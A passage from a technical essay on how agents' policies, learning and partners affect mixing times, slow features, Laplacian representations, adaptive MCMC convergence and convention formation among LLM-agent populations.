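In another pattern of movement, the rat kept looking at a point on the wall while it walked around, and the point drifted slowly along the wall. Franzius and colleagues suggest that this is closer to how primates move. Head direction no longer changed slowly, since an animal that watches something while walking past it has to turn its head quickly. Position didn't change especially slowly either. The slowest features depended on the point the rat was looking at, and hardly at all on where it stood. The final layer's responses resembled *spatial-view cells*, neurons in monkeys that fire when the animal looks at a particular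 place.

The formula still works if n counts cycles of the viewpoint around the walls. But a wave in the viewpoint is a complicated mixture of many products of waves in position and head direction, just as "in the chair" is a mixture of the room, the end and the diagonal. It therefore doesn't appear anywhere on the earlier list. Some of these features showed diagonal stripes when the researchers plotted them by position for a fixed head direction.

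The functions also change when the agent's behavior varies from place to place. According to the same theory, features vary more finely where the rat moves slowly, for example near walls. They also become flatter where it spends more time. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott, 2025) shows how strong the second effect can be. In that paper, an agent moves one step at a time along a line of 200 positions. If it steps right with probability 0.5, the slow features are regular waves along the whole line. If the probability is 0.48, every feature is nearly flat at the left end and large at the right.

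A difference of 0.02 compounds from one position to the next. The agent visits each position 0.48/0.52 times as often as its left-hand neighbour, so it spends about half its time in the nine leftmost positions and visits the leftmost about eight million times as often as the rightmost. The variance of a feature is an average weighted by these visits. If the agent spends a share μ of its time at a position, a feature with variance 1 cannot exceed 1/√μ there, so it can vary much less across the often-visited positions on the left than across the rarely visited ones on the right.

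This is a problem for an agent with a goal, because it tends to spend its time near the goal. Schüler and colleagues used slow features to approximate the *value function*, the future reward an agent can expect from each position. On the line, features from goal-directed movement did worse than features from random movement, because they were flattest around the reward, where the value function peaks. Features from an agent that avoided the goal did best.

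### What a short list leaves out

A defender of premise 3 could reply that these agents don't disagree. The same three coordinates, two for position and one for direction, describe every pattern of movement, and even the viewpoint can be calculated from them. An agent that kept the whole list of features would know all three coordinates, whatever order the features were in. On this view, the policy affects only how much each variable is emphasized, and the underlying variables are properties of the room.

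This is right about the complete list, but a summary keeps only the features above some cutoff and loses the rest. In the simulations with independent movement, the final layer received only the 16 slowest features at v = 32 and the 8 slowest at v = 0.08. By the formula, the first summary contains nothing about direction and the second contains nothing about position. Since position and direction were independent, neither summary could be translated into the other, even approximately. Extending the first summary down the list to include direction would require keeping more than two thousand other features first.

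Agents can partly correct for their own movement, however. Franzius and colleagues tried this with a more realistic rat, which kept its head within 90 degrees of the direction in which it was walking. They set the relative rotational speed to 0.6, at which the formula would put direction near the top of the list. But the first feature that depended noticeably on direction came sixteenth, probably because the rat also had to turn whenever it changed course. They then trained a second set of features on the same kind of movement but reduced the learning rate during fast turns. This set mostly encoded direction, although its seventh and eighth features still depended on position. The method fails if the rat hardly ever walks fast while turning little.

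Schüler and colleagues tested correcting for uneven visits by multiplying each feature at each position by √μ. On the line, this roughly restores the regular waves, and it improved the approximations for goal-directed agents. But the corrected features don't cross zero in the same places as those of a random walker. Both corrections also require deciding which movements or places should count more, which can't be determined from the environment.

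In a counterpart to the two-room world, Franzius and colleagues report from unpublished simulations that when a rat lives in several rooms and seldom moves between them, some of its slow features encode which room it is in. With two rooms, a single feature is enough. This result depends on the rat seldom changing rooms, since the feature would rank lower in slowness if the rat ran back and forth.

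### Successor and Laplacian features

Researchers in reinforcement learning often describe states by features of the same family. The *successor representation* of a state lists how often the agent can expect to visit every state in future, with visits k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for some discount factor γ below 1. As a matrix, it is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and P is the transition matrix of the induced chain. Seabrook and Wiskott show that M has the same eigenvectors as P, and that each eigenvalue λ becomes 1/(1 − γλ). In the original two-room world with γ = 0.95, an agent that starts in A with θ = 0.01 can expect 17.2 discounted visits to A and 2.8 to B. With θ = 0.25, the figures are 11.0 and 9.0. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the dynamics in this representation as policy-dependent.

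The *graph Laplacian* treats states as points in a network and transitions as weighted links. In the simplest case it is I − P, so it again has the eigenvectors of P. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) defines it with respect to a policy and uses only the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues as features. The first few encode large structures such as rooms, and later ones add local detail. With suitable scaling, the squared distance between two states approximates their *commute time*, the expected number of steps for a random walk to go from one to the other and back. In the two-room world, the commute time is 2/θ, or 200 steps for θ = 0.01 and 8 for θ = 0.25. The paper's planning method, which uses these features, outperformed common alternatives on a selection of navigation and control tasks.

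Laplacian features are defined without a reward, so an agent can reuse them for new tasks. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues, 2026) lists this among their advantages. But agents usually choose their policies to earn some reward, and the reward then influences the features through the policy. The paper also shows that if one approximates a policy's value function with the exact first k features, the mean squared error is at most the variance of the reward divided by the product of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue and the eigenvalue of the first feature left out. The variance and both eigenvalues depend on the policy.

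Much of this dependence is easy to overlook because researchers so often use the same uniformly random policy, which chooses every action with equal probability. In *The Laplacian in RL* (2018), the features reflect the walls of a maze "if we use a uniformly random behavior policy". *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) also uses this policy, with random starting points. Seabrook and Wiskott give sensible reasons for using it, including that it makes their chain ergodic and their results comparable with earlier work. It can also simplify the mathematics by making the transition matrix symmetric, though Giorgi and colleagues point out that symmetry excludes most cases of practical interest. Giorgi and colleagues' theory covers other policies, but their main experiments, on 15-by-15 grids, use the uniform one.

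Despite these reasons, uniform behaviour is not a property of the environment. As with mixing times, the result depends on the list of actions. In the four corners, that list can determine whether the room or the end is the slow variable.

Moderate departures from the convention sometimes matter little. *Shift Before You Learn* (2025) replaced uniformly random data from a maze with data from 80% random and 20% goal-seeking actions. The agent visited the centre of the maze more often, but features from the new data were almost as good for reaching goals. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise found that learned distances remained reliable when the data covered the states somewhat unevenly, though not under the most extreme imbalance tested.

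These results are compatible with the large effect of a 0.02 bias on the line. The goal-seeking actions in the maze were averaged over all possible goals, so their biases largely cancelled out, whereas every step on the line had the same slight bias, which could build up over 200 positions. An agent that keeps pursuing one goal is more like the agent on the line.

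## When the agent learns, there may be no fixed process to measure

Each occupant of the two rooms so far has kept to one policy for its whole life. An agent that learns changes its policy as it goes, so its transition probabilities change too, and no single table P describes its experience. This is a problem for premise 1, which requires one process with definite probabilities. (Changes that come from outside the learner can cause the same trouble.)

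Some learners change their policy at almost every step. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, estimates the future reward from each action in each state. It revises one estimate after every step and mostly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) note that earlier analyses of such learners usually assume that every policy mixes at some minimum rate, or that the policy changes much more slowly than the estimates do. Their own proof assumes only that some policy can get from every state to every other, even if the learner never follows it, and that the learner takes a fixed share of its actions at random. The estimates then approach the right values, so learning can succeed without a uniform mixing time, though this does not settle how quickly the agent's past stops affecting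 its experience.

### Forgetting without convergence

A fixed chain with finitely many states forgets its starting point, meaning that later probabilities become the same from any start, exactly when it converges to one stationary distribution from every start. A chain that starts in the stationary distribution stays there, so if the chain forgets its starting point, it must approach that distribution from any other start too. When the transition probabilities keep changing, there may be no distribution that stays the same, and this argument fails.

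Mathematicians therefore use two definitions for chains with changing probabilities, both given in *Ergodic Theory of Inhomogeneous Quantum Processes* (2025). A process is *weakly ergodic* if, from any step onward, the total variation distance between the distributions from any two starting points tends to 0. It is *strongly ergodic* if all these distributions also approach one fixed distribution. *Merging and stability for time inhomogeneous finite Markov chains* (2010) describes weak ergodicity as the tendency to forget the distant past. One of the earliest works it lists is Émile Borel's note on shuffling cards by a method that changes over time.

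At each step, wherever it is, an agent goes to its favourite room with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1, and its favourite changes every 100 steps. This process is weakly ergodic, because the starting room has no effect on where the agent is after one step, but it isn't strongly ergodic, because the probability of being in room A keeps switching between 0.9 and 0.1. *Time inhomogeneous Markov chains with wave-like behavior* (2010) studies other chains whose distributions keep moving in a pattern that doesn't depend on the start.

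Distance depends only on how quickly the chain forgets its starting point, so a natural replacement for the mixing time is the *merging time*, the number of steps until the distributions from any two starting points are within a chosen distance of each other. According to *Quantitative merging for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains in non-decreasing environments via functional inequalities* (2024), the merging time of a fixed chain matches its mixing time up to a constant factor. When the chain changes, the merging time can also depend on when the count begins.

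### An agent that settles down

Suppose the agent in the two-room world switches rooms at step k with probability θₖ, which decreases as the agent learns. Step k now multiplies the gap between the agent's probability of being in A and ½ by 1 − 2θₖ. If two copies of the agent are in different rooms at step t, the total variation distance between their distributions at step T is the product of these factors from step t + 1 to step T. This product measures how much the agent's room at step T still depends on its room at step t.

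Łatuszyński and Rosenthal (2013), in *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms*, use θₖ = 1/k as an example. The process here begins with the move at step 3, because θ = ½ at step 2 would erase the starting room at once. Each factor is (k − 2)/k, and nearly everything in the product cancels, which leaves

dependence = t(t − 1) / (T(T − 1)).

The dependence tends to 0 as T grows, so the agent does forget. But for large t it is close to (t/T)², which depends on the ratio of the two times and not their difference, so a hundred steps cover less distance later in the agent's experience. From step 100, the dependence falls to a quarter by step 200. From step 1,000, it falls only to 83% by step 1,100 and doesn't reach a quarter until step 2,000.

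One could fix this by measuring time on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the agent's age counts as the same distance. But the right scale depends on how the agent learns, so the logarithm would be wrong under a different schedule for θ.

With θₖ = 1/k², no rescaling helps. The dependence between the start and step T levels off at about 0.43, and the agent has a probability of exactly 2/3 of never leaving its first room. Its distance from the uniform distribution falls below the usual threshold of 1/4 at step 14, but then levels off at about 0.217. In a fixed chain, passing the threshold guarantees that the distance will keep shrinking towards 0.

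The two schedules differ in the sum of all the θₖ, which is the expected number of moves over an infinite lifetime. The sum is infinite for θₖ = 1/k and about 0.39 for θₖ = 1/k². The dependence can never fall below 1 minus twice the expected number of moves, so if an agent's expected number of remaining moves is less than one half, its future position always depends partly on its current one.

Every θ in both schedules belongs to a policy that would mix if the agent kept it. One could therefore freeze the current policy and use its mixing time as the unit of distance. The table compares this frozen mixing time with the merging time, with a distance of ½ between the two copies as the threshold. (In the two-room world, this is the same as a distance of 1/4 from uniform.)

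| Current step | Frozen mixing time, θₖ = 1/k | Merging time, θₖ = 1/k | Frozen mixing time, θₖ = 1/k² | Merging time, θₖ = 1/k² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 35 | never |
| 100 | 35 | 42 | 3,466 | never |
| 1,000 | 347 | 415 | 346,574 | never |

When θₖ = 1/k, the frozen policy gives a reasonable estimate of the time to the first threshold, but the error grows with the delay. If the policy were frozen at step 100, the dependence would fall below 0.001 after ten of its mixing times, but under the changing policy it is still 0.049 at that point. When θₖ = 1/k², freezing the policy at step 100 would halve the dependence in 3,466 steps, but under the changing policy only about 2% of it ever disappears.

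### Samplers that adjust themselves

Statisticians have studied the problem of frozen policies in detail because it arises in Markov chain Monte Carlo, where the chain's stationary distribution is the *target distribution* the user wants to sample from. The chain has settings, such as the typical size of a move, and bad settings make it mix slowly. An *adaptive* sampler adjusts its settings as it runs, based on its samples so far. Every frozen setting has the target as its stationary distribution, so if the sampler approaches a different distribution, the adaptation must be the cause.

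In *Lecture 12*, a set of slides on Monte Carlo methods, Liang (2026) uses the transition table of the two-room world to show how this can happen. With any fixed θ, the agent spends equal time in both rooms. But if θ is 0.01 whenever the agent is in A and 0.1 whenever it is in B, the agent spends 91% of its time in A.

*On adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Atchadé and Rosenthal, 2005) gives a more realistic example of failure. Its sampler has three states, numbered 1, 3 and 4, and its target distribution gives each a probability of 1/3. At each step, the sampler proposes a move up or down by a fixed distance, and stays where it is if the move would lead outside the three states. The distance is 2 if its last proposal succeeded and 1 if it failed. With a small probability, the sampler instead draws one of the three states at random. The rule seems sensible because it tries shorter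 moves when longer ones fail.

If the distance is fixed at 1 or at 2, the sampler spends a third of its time in each state in the long run. With the adaptive rule, and random draws on one step in a thousand, it spends 98.98% of its time in state 1. State 1 has no neighbour at distance 1, so after one failed proposal there, the sampler keeps proposing moves of length 1, which all fail, until a random draw lets it leave about 1,500 steps later. It then spends only about 16 steps in states 3 and 4 before it gets stuck in state 1 again, because moves of length 2 lead easily from 3 to 1.

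The frozen chains are just as misleading about how fast the adaptive process settles. Each has a mixing time of 981 steps, because random draws are the only way out of some part of the state space. The adaptive process settles into its own lopsided distribution in fewer than 30 steps from any start.

### Diminishing adaptation and containment

Roberts and Rosenthal (2005), in *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC*, give two conditions that together rule out such failures. One of them, *diminishing adaptation*, limits how much an update of the settings can change the probabilities of the next state. The largest such change, over all current states, must tend to 0 in probability, which means that the chance of it exceeding any given positive size tends to 0.

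*Containment* limits how long the frozen chains may take to approach the target. If the settings are frozen at step n, the chain needs some number of steps, starting from its current state, to come within a distance ε of the target. For every ε and every small probability δ, there must be one cap for all n that this number exceeds with probability at most δ at each step.

When both conditions hold, the distribution of the sampler's state converges to the target. The settings need not converge, and the total amount of adaptation can be infinite. The proof compares the real process with a frozen copy, which starts N steps before the present and keeps its settings fixed from then on. N is chosen to be large enough for the frozen chains to come close to the target. Eventually the settings hardly change over N steps, so the copy will almost certainly follow the same path as the real process. Since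 the copy is close to the target by now, the real process is too.

The three-state sampler violates diminishing adaptation because it keeps switching between two quite different tables. The agent with θₖ = 1/k satisfies it, since θ changes by less and less, but violates containment, since the frozen mixing times grow without limit. Łatuszyński and Rosenthal show that if adaptation diminishes but containment fails, then for any number of steps M, the process has a non-vanishing probability of needing more than M further steps to converge from its current position. They call such algorithms *AdapFail* and advise against using them. The agent with θₖ = 1/k still converges to equal time in both rooms, so containment isn't necessary for convergence, but without it no fixed number of steps can serve as the unit of distance.

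If adaptation doesn't diminish, the mixing times of the frozen policies can be misleadingly long or short. Łatuszyński and Rosenthal mention a scheme that alternates between a good chain and one that never moves. In the two-room world, this could mean θ = 0.25 at odd steps and θ = 0 at even ones. The agent still forgets its starting room quickly, at half the usual speed, even though one of its two frozen policies has an infinite mixing time.

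The opposite case needs more than two states. Roberts and Rosenthal describe two ergodic chains on four states with the same stationary distribution, so either chain run alone converges to that distribution from any starting state. The first chain always moves from state 1 to state 2, and the second always moves from state 2 to state 1. A process that starts in state 1 and alternates between the chains, beginning with the first, moves back and forth between these two states forever and never reaches the other two.

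### When the frozen policy is a good guide

The frozen policy describes the present well when learning is slow compared with mixing. *Stable adiabatic times for Markov chains* (Bradford, Kovchegov and Nguyen, 2012) studies a transition table that changes in equal steps from one ergodic chain to another. Let m be the number of steps the final chain needs to come within ε/2 of its stationary distribution from any start. If the change takes at least 2m²/ε steps, the process ends within ε of the final stationary distribution, and some pairs of chains need a time of this order. Staying within ε of the current stationary distribution throughout is harder to guarantee, but on the order of m⁴/ε³ steps are enough, where m is now the largest such number for any table along the way.

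These guarantees cover the worst cases, and simple worlds can need far less time. Suppose an agent's probabilities of leaving A and B always add up to 0.02, so the second eigenvalue stays at 0.98. The agent gradually shifts its preference from A to B, and the stationary probability of A falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.1. For ε = 0.1, m is 144 steps, and the first guarantee requires about 415,000 steps while the second requires hundreds of billions. But the agent's probability of being in A lags behind the stationary value by at most 49 times the change per step, so spreading the shift over about 400 steps keeps the lag within 0.1 throughout.

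Even small changes per step matter if mixing is slow, because they add up over one mixing time. With θₖ = 1/k, θ falls by about a quarter during one frozen mixing time, however old the agent is, so the frozen mixing time never becomes exact. With θₖ = 1/√k, the fall during one mixing time shrinks towards zero. At step 10,000, θ is 0.01, and the frozen mixing time and the merging time are both 35 steps. By step 1,000,000, both have risen to 347. In this case the frozen policy gives the right unit for the moment, but the unit lengthens as the agent ages.

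Slow learning also has little effect on long-run averages, such as the share of time an agent spends in A. *An Invitation to Adaptive Markov Chain Monte Carlo Convergence Theory* (Laitinen and Vihola, 2024) splits the error in such an average into ordinary random fluctuation, an effect of the start and end that soon becomes negligible, and a part that comes only from changes in the transition table. If all the frozen chains share a stationary distribution and converge at some common minimum rate, as the paper assumes, the last part is at most the average change per step multiplied by a factor that grows roughly with the square of the mixing time. For an agent that keeps θ between 0.01 and 0.99, the factor is 2,500, so if θ changes by 0.00001 per step on average, learning shifts the share of time in A by at most 0.025. This bound depends only on the average change, so the agent can still make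 an occasional large change.

### A policy that remembers

Most of these results assume that every frozen chain has the same stationary distribution. Samplers have this property by design, but an agent's policies generally don't, because learning is supposed to change where the agent spends its time. The changing policy can then carry information about the past, even if the chain under each frozen policy becomes independent of its starting state immediately.

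For example, an agent might form a habit as it moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it goes to A with a probability equal to the share of its past visits that were to A, and otherwise to B. It starts by counting one imaginary visit to each room. If the policy were frozen at any point, it would mix in a single step, because the current room doesn't affect the next. The updates also shrink, because one more visit changes the share less and less.

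Still, the effect of the agent's first real visit never fades. If that visit was to A, the count stands at two visits to one, so the probability of A at the next step is 2/3. Later visits may push A's share of the count up or down, but its expected value stays the same, so the probability of A, given that first visit, is 2/3 at every later step. If the first visit was to B, the probability is 1/3, so the dependence on the first visit remains 1/3 however many steps follow. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Diminishing adaptation and containment do not prevent this lasting dependence, because their guarantee applies only when the frozen chains have a common target.

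### Adding the learner to the state

A defender of premise 1 can reply that the state was incomplete. The state should include everything that determines the next step, including a learner's current settings. For the habit-forming agent, that means adding its count of visits, and for an agent with a falling θ, the step number. With these additions, the process has one fixed table of probabilities, just as the agent that remembered its last three rooms became an ordinary chain with eight states.

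This reply is correct about premise 1. Roberts and Rosenthal note that an adaptive sampler's state and settings together typically form a Markov chain. *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (Chotard, 2026) makes this part of the definition and adds any variables that control the adaptation. For the three-state sampler, the current and previous states are enough. Atchadé and Rosenthal show that the resulting chain of nine pairs is ergodic, so it has a stationary distribution and a finite mixing time. Its stationary distribution is the lopsided one, which could not be found by examining either frozen chain.

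Premise 2 is harder to save because learning need not return to any earlier setting, whereas the sampler keeps returning to the same few pairs. In the enlarged chain for θₖ = 1/k, the step number only goes up, so the chain never visits a state twice and has no stationary distribution. Two copies that start with different step numbers are never in the same state at the same time, so the total variation distance between their distributions stays at 1. This difference persists even though the effect of the starting room fades. The habit-forming agent's count of visits has the same effect as the step number.

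The enlarged chain can lack a stationary distribution even with only two settings. In an example that Roberts and Rosenthal call "Stairway to Heaven", a sampler moves on an infinite staircase, and its target distribution gives the lowest steps the highest probability. The sampler would converge to the target if it kept either setting fixed. But it changes setting when it rejects a move, which lets it continue upwards, and it turns back only after two rejections in a row. At height i, the probability of turning back is roughly 2/i², which shrinks so fast that the sampler eventually stops turning back and climbs for ever.

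Premise 2 also requires a mixing time that is short compared with the agent's lifetime, and a real learner's finite memory doesn't guarantee this. Finite memory means that the learner's enlarged state can take only finitely many values and must eventually repeat. But a learner with just 100 on-off settings has about 10³⁰ combinations, and nothing ensures that it will revisit one while anyone is there to measure it. Chotard makes a related point about samplers whose convergence proofs assume a limit on the settings. Such a proof is misleading if the sampler converges only because of a limit that it never reaches in practice.

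Even when the enlarged chain mixes in a reasonable time, that time depends on how the agent learns. If the habit-forming agent recorded only its most recent visits and sometimes picked a room at random, the chain would be ergodic, but a longer record would make the agent's habits last longer.

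## Other adapting agents and changing environments

An agent that has stopped learning can still face changing probabilities because its environment may change. Other agents respond to what it did, so they can retain information about its actions even after it has forgotten them. Changes such as the seasons or the rusting of a hinge don't depend on what the agent did, so they provide no record of its past.

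### Memory held by a partner

Suppose the agent plays a game with a partner for many rounds, and in each round both decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then always defects. If the agent tosses a coin to choose its first move and always cooperates after that, the partner's move in any later round shows how the coin fell. The total variation distance between the two cases stays at 1 for the rest of the game, even if the agent keeps no record of its first move.

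This lasts only as long as the agent makes no mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of defecting by accident in each later round, an agent that began by cooperating will eventually set off the same punishment, and the partner will end up defecting whichever move the agent made first. After t further rounds, the dependence on the first move is 0.99ᵗ, which falls below a half after 69 rounds.

A partner with very little memory can also preserve the influence of the past. Suppose each player copies the other's last move, with a 1% chance of error. Let cooperation count as +1 and defection as −1. If one player's move is m, the other's next move has an expected value of 0.99m − 0.01m = 0.98m. The first player then copies that move, which gives an expected value of 0.98²m. The dependence is multiplied by 0.98 each round and falls below a half after 35 rounds, as in the two-room world with θ = 0.01. The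 mixing time for the pair of moves is slightly longer, at 44 rounds, because the influence of both players' first moves has to fade.

Each player remembers only one round, but while they copy each other, a move affects their play for dozens of rounds. If one player stops copying and instead cooperates 99% of the time, its first move affects the partner's next move and nothing after that. The rate of forgetting depends on both players, so an agent may find a different rate with each new partner.

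A defender of premise 1 can again enlarge the state, adding one bit for the partner who never forgives and the last pair of moves for the two copiers. The mixing time then depends on the partner's policy as well as the agent's. If the partner learns, the state must also include everything it has learned, which the agent usually can't observe.

### Learning players who never settle

When both players learn, their policies may keep changing forever. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied this in rock–paper–scissors. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, while a tie can be worth a different amount to each player. The frequency with which a player chooses a move changes at a rate equal to that frequency multiplied by the move's advantage. The advantage is the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mix minus the player's overall average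 payoff. This rule averages out the randomness of individual rounds, so the frequencies follow a deterministic path.

In the zero-sum version, whatever one player gains from a tie the other loses. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but the players don't approach it. If ties are worth nothing, the frequencies of the players' moves follow regular orbits that nearly repeat. The paper reports detailed measurements for five starting points. Three of them led to chaos when a tie was worth 0.25 to one player and −0.25 to the other, and four did when it was worth 0.5 and −0.5.

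In a chaotic system, paths that start very close together separate exponentially. The rate of separation is the *Lyapunov exponent*, and its reciprocal, the *Lyapunov time*, is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the Lyapunov time as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. The actual horizon also depends on how precisely one knows the starting state. The largest exponent that Sato and colleagues report is 0.0616, which gives a Lyapunov time of about 16 time units. An error of one part in a million would need about 224 units to grow to full size, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only 112 more.

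In this game, some information about the players' starting point survives the chaos. Sato and colleagues derive a conserved quantity for the zero-sum version that is equivalent to the product of all six frequencies. Learning never changes this product, which is 1/729 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else. Anyone who knows the players' frequencies at a later time can therefore work out the product at the start. Regular orbits also lie among the chaotic ones, and players who start on a regular orbit stay on it. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that this system keeps returning almost exactly to its initial state, while the large, chaotic populations of learners that the paper studies do not.

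If the two tie payoffs don't sum to zero, the players' behaviour can slow down over time. With ties worth −0.1 to one player and 0.05 to the other, the players move from rock to paper to scissors, and the time they stay near each grows in proportion to the time elapsed. No fixed number of steps can then serve as a unit of distance, as with the agent whose θ fell as 1/k.

Rock–paper–scissors could be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random games with 50 possible moves for each player. They varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). Each player keeps a score Q for every move. At each update, it multiplies the score by 1 − α, which sets how quickly it forgets past payoffs, and adds the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves. It then plays each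 move with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how strongly it favours high-scoring moves.

The players tended to settle on fixed strategies when the game was close to zero-sum and their memory was short. With unrelated payoffs and long memory, they usually ended up in cycles or chaos. Some of the chaos had so many dimensions that it was practically indistinguishable from noise. In other runs the strategies wandered for a long time and then suddenly settled. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the range of settings with stable learning shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

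### What cycles and chaos do to mixing

A cycle's phase is its position in the cycle at a given moment. Without noise, two copies that start at different phases stay at different phases, so the total variation distance between them remains at 1. Noise erases information about the starting phase, but often slowly. Suppose two players' joint behaviour passes through three phases, one per step, and fails to advance one time in a hundred. The slow variable is then the phase relative to the clock, and information about the starting phase fades by about 1.5% per step, taking 46 steps to halve.

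How quickly players forget payoffs is a poor measure of how long their past affects their play. With α = 0.01, a payoff loses half its weight in 69 updates, but players in a perfect cycle keep their phase indefinitely. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that learners in a cycle can also earn a constant average reward while their policies keep rotating, so their training looks finished when it isn't.

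Chaos removes fine detail about where a process started, as collisions do in a gas, but some quantities can still be conserved. If the process cannot move between regions, its current region also shows which one it started in. A positive Lyapunov exponent therefore doesn't guarantee a finite mixing time.

These studies have limits as models of real learners. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that averaging hides the randomness in exploration, the environment and the learning updates, so they model each learner's settings as a random process coupled to the others. This matters for forgetting because noise can blur the phase of a cycle or move the players from one pattern to another. Galla and Farmer say that settings fitted to experiments with people fall near or inside the chaotic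 region, although most of those experiments used small games.

A general limit on how long the past influences learning agents seems unlikely. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites a result that agents learning a suitable game can reproduce the dynamics of any complex system. If so, we can infer almost nothing about how quickly the past's influence will fade from knowing only that the other agents learn.

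### Steering other learners

An agent can also use its partner's memory to choose what happens in the long run. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) adds every agent's current policy to the state, along with the rules for updating those policies. In this model, the process eventually settles into a constant or periodic pattern, which generally depends on the initial state and policies.

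One of their tests uses a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but disagree about whether it should be Bach or Stravinsky. The agent prefers Bach, and its partner is a Q-learner whose initial estimates favour Stravinsky. The agent trained with their method keeps choosing Bach and earns nothing until the partner's estimate for Stravinsky falls below its estimate for Bach. From then on, both choose Bach, and the agent earns its highest reward of 2 per round. Another agent, which also anticipates its partner's learning but gives less weight to distant rewards, often settles for Stravinsky.

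Both agents faced the same partner with the same initial estimates, so how long the partner's initial preference mattered depended on the agent's goals and patience. An outside observer measuring how long that preference lasted would get different results for the two pairs.

Kim and colleagues also describe a way to remove the dependence on the start. If every agent adds some noise to its policy updates, so that it can get from any policy to any other, and the noise then shrinks towards zero, the long-run pattern is unique. But the noise must shrink slowly enough. The two-room agent with θₖ = 1/k² can reach either room at every step, yet the room it started in always has some effect on where it is likely to be. Even when the long-run pattern is unique, the process may take longer to reach it than an agent lives.

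### Populations of language-model agents

In a larger group, the past can persist as a shared convention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash choose among ten letters. Each agent had three neighbours. In every round, two neighbours each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The researchers ran 432 simulations of 1,600 rounds on eight networks.

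In 2,000 trials without memory, the model showed no clear preference among the letters, so early choices and chance mostly determined which letter caught on. An agent took part in one round in eight on average, so ten interactions covered about 80 rounds. A convention can last much longer than that, because agents who recently saw their neighbours use a letter expect them to use it again. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that this kind of reasoning about the partner's next choice described the agents' behaviour well.

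Longer memory slowed the approach to a steady state in decentralized networks but sped it up in centralized ones, where the group often locked into several competing conventions. The study excluded unlimited memory because early interactions would then have remained informative for the whole run.

Other studies also find that how an interaction starts affects how agents behave later. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents told to plan over many rounds changed their actions very slowly, and their behaviour depended on their random first action. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) reports that LLM agents partly approach the economic equilibrium in simple conditions but systematically depart from it once they have a history.

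Regular random changes can make a population's state depend less on its past. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who copied one another's more successful AI assistants and occasionally switched at random. Over 2,000 generations, the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix instead of becoming uniform. This is evidence for a long-run distribution but not for a mixing time, because the study explicitly doesn't estimate how long a real population would take to get there.

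### Recurring and one-way change

An environment can also change by itself. If the change recurs, a larger state can often account for it. Riemer and colleagues point out that a process with fixed probabilities appears non-stationary to an agent that cannot observe which task it is in. Including the task in the state removes this apparent change.

In the two-room world, the door might stick in damp weather, so that an agent that always behaves the same way changes rooms with probability 0.01 per step when it is damp and 0.25 when it is dry. Suppose the weather changes with probability 0.001 per step. Someone who recorded only the rooms would see θ shift about every thousand steps. If the state includes the weather, a single table covers both damp and dry conditions, but the mixing time is at least 347 steps because the weather takes that long to mix. The weather is a slow variable that the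 agent's actions don't affect.

Seasons of fixed length, like the scheduled tasks in the Atari experiment, make the enlarged chain periodic, so it never mixes. But the date is known, and one can still ask how quickly the influence of everything else about the past fades given the date.

If the door's hinge slowly rusts, the change goes only one way. Adding the date to the state then gives a process with no stationary distribution, as with the agent whose θ kept falling. Any workable notion of distance therefore has to rely on forgetting alone.

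### Dependence without a stationary distribution

Statisticians have coefficients that do this. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, use one that compares two predictions of the future from time t + a onwards. One prediction uses everything that happened up to time t, and the other uses none of it. For a delay of a steps, the coefficient is

β(a) = the largest value, over all t, of the average of ‖P(future from t + a, given the past up to t) − P(future from t + a)‖,

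where the bars stand for total variation distance and the average is over possible pasts. A stricter version, φ(a), takes the worst past instead of the average one, so β(a) is never larger than φ(a). The process is *mixing* in this sense if the coefficient tends to 0 as the delay grows.

The definition does not use a stationary distribution, so it also applies to processes that have none. Suppose a thermometer outside the building gives readings with independent random errors of standard deviation 1 degree, while the true temperature rises by 0.01 degrees per step. Given the rate of warming, earlier readings carry no information about later ones, so β(a) and φ(a) are 0 for every delay of at least one step. But the process has no stationary distribution, because the expected reading keeps rising. After 100 steps the distribution of readings has moved by 1 degree and is at a total variation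 distance of 0.38 from the original, and after 1,000 steps the two hardly overlap.

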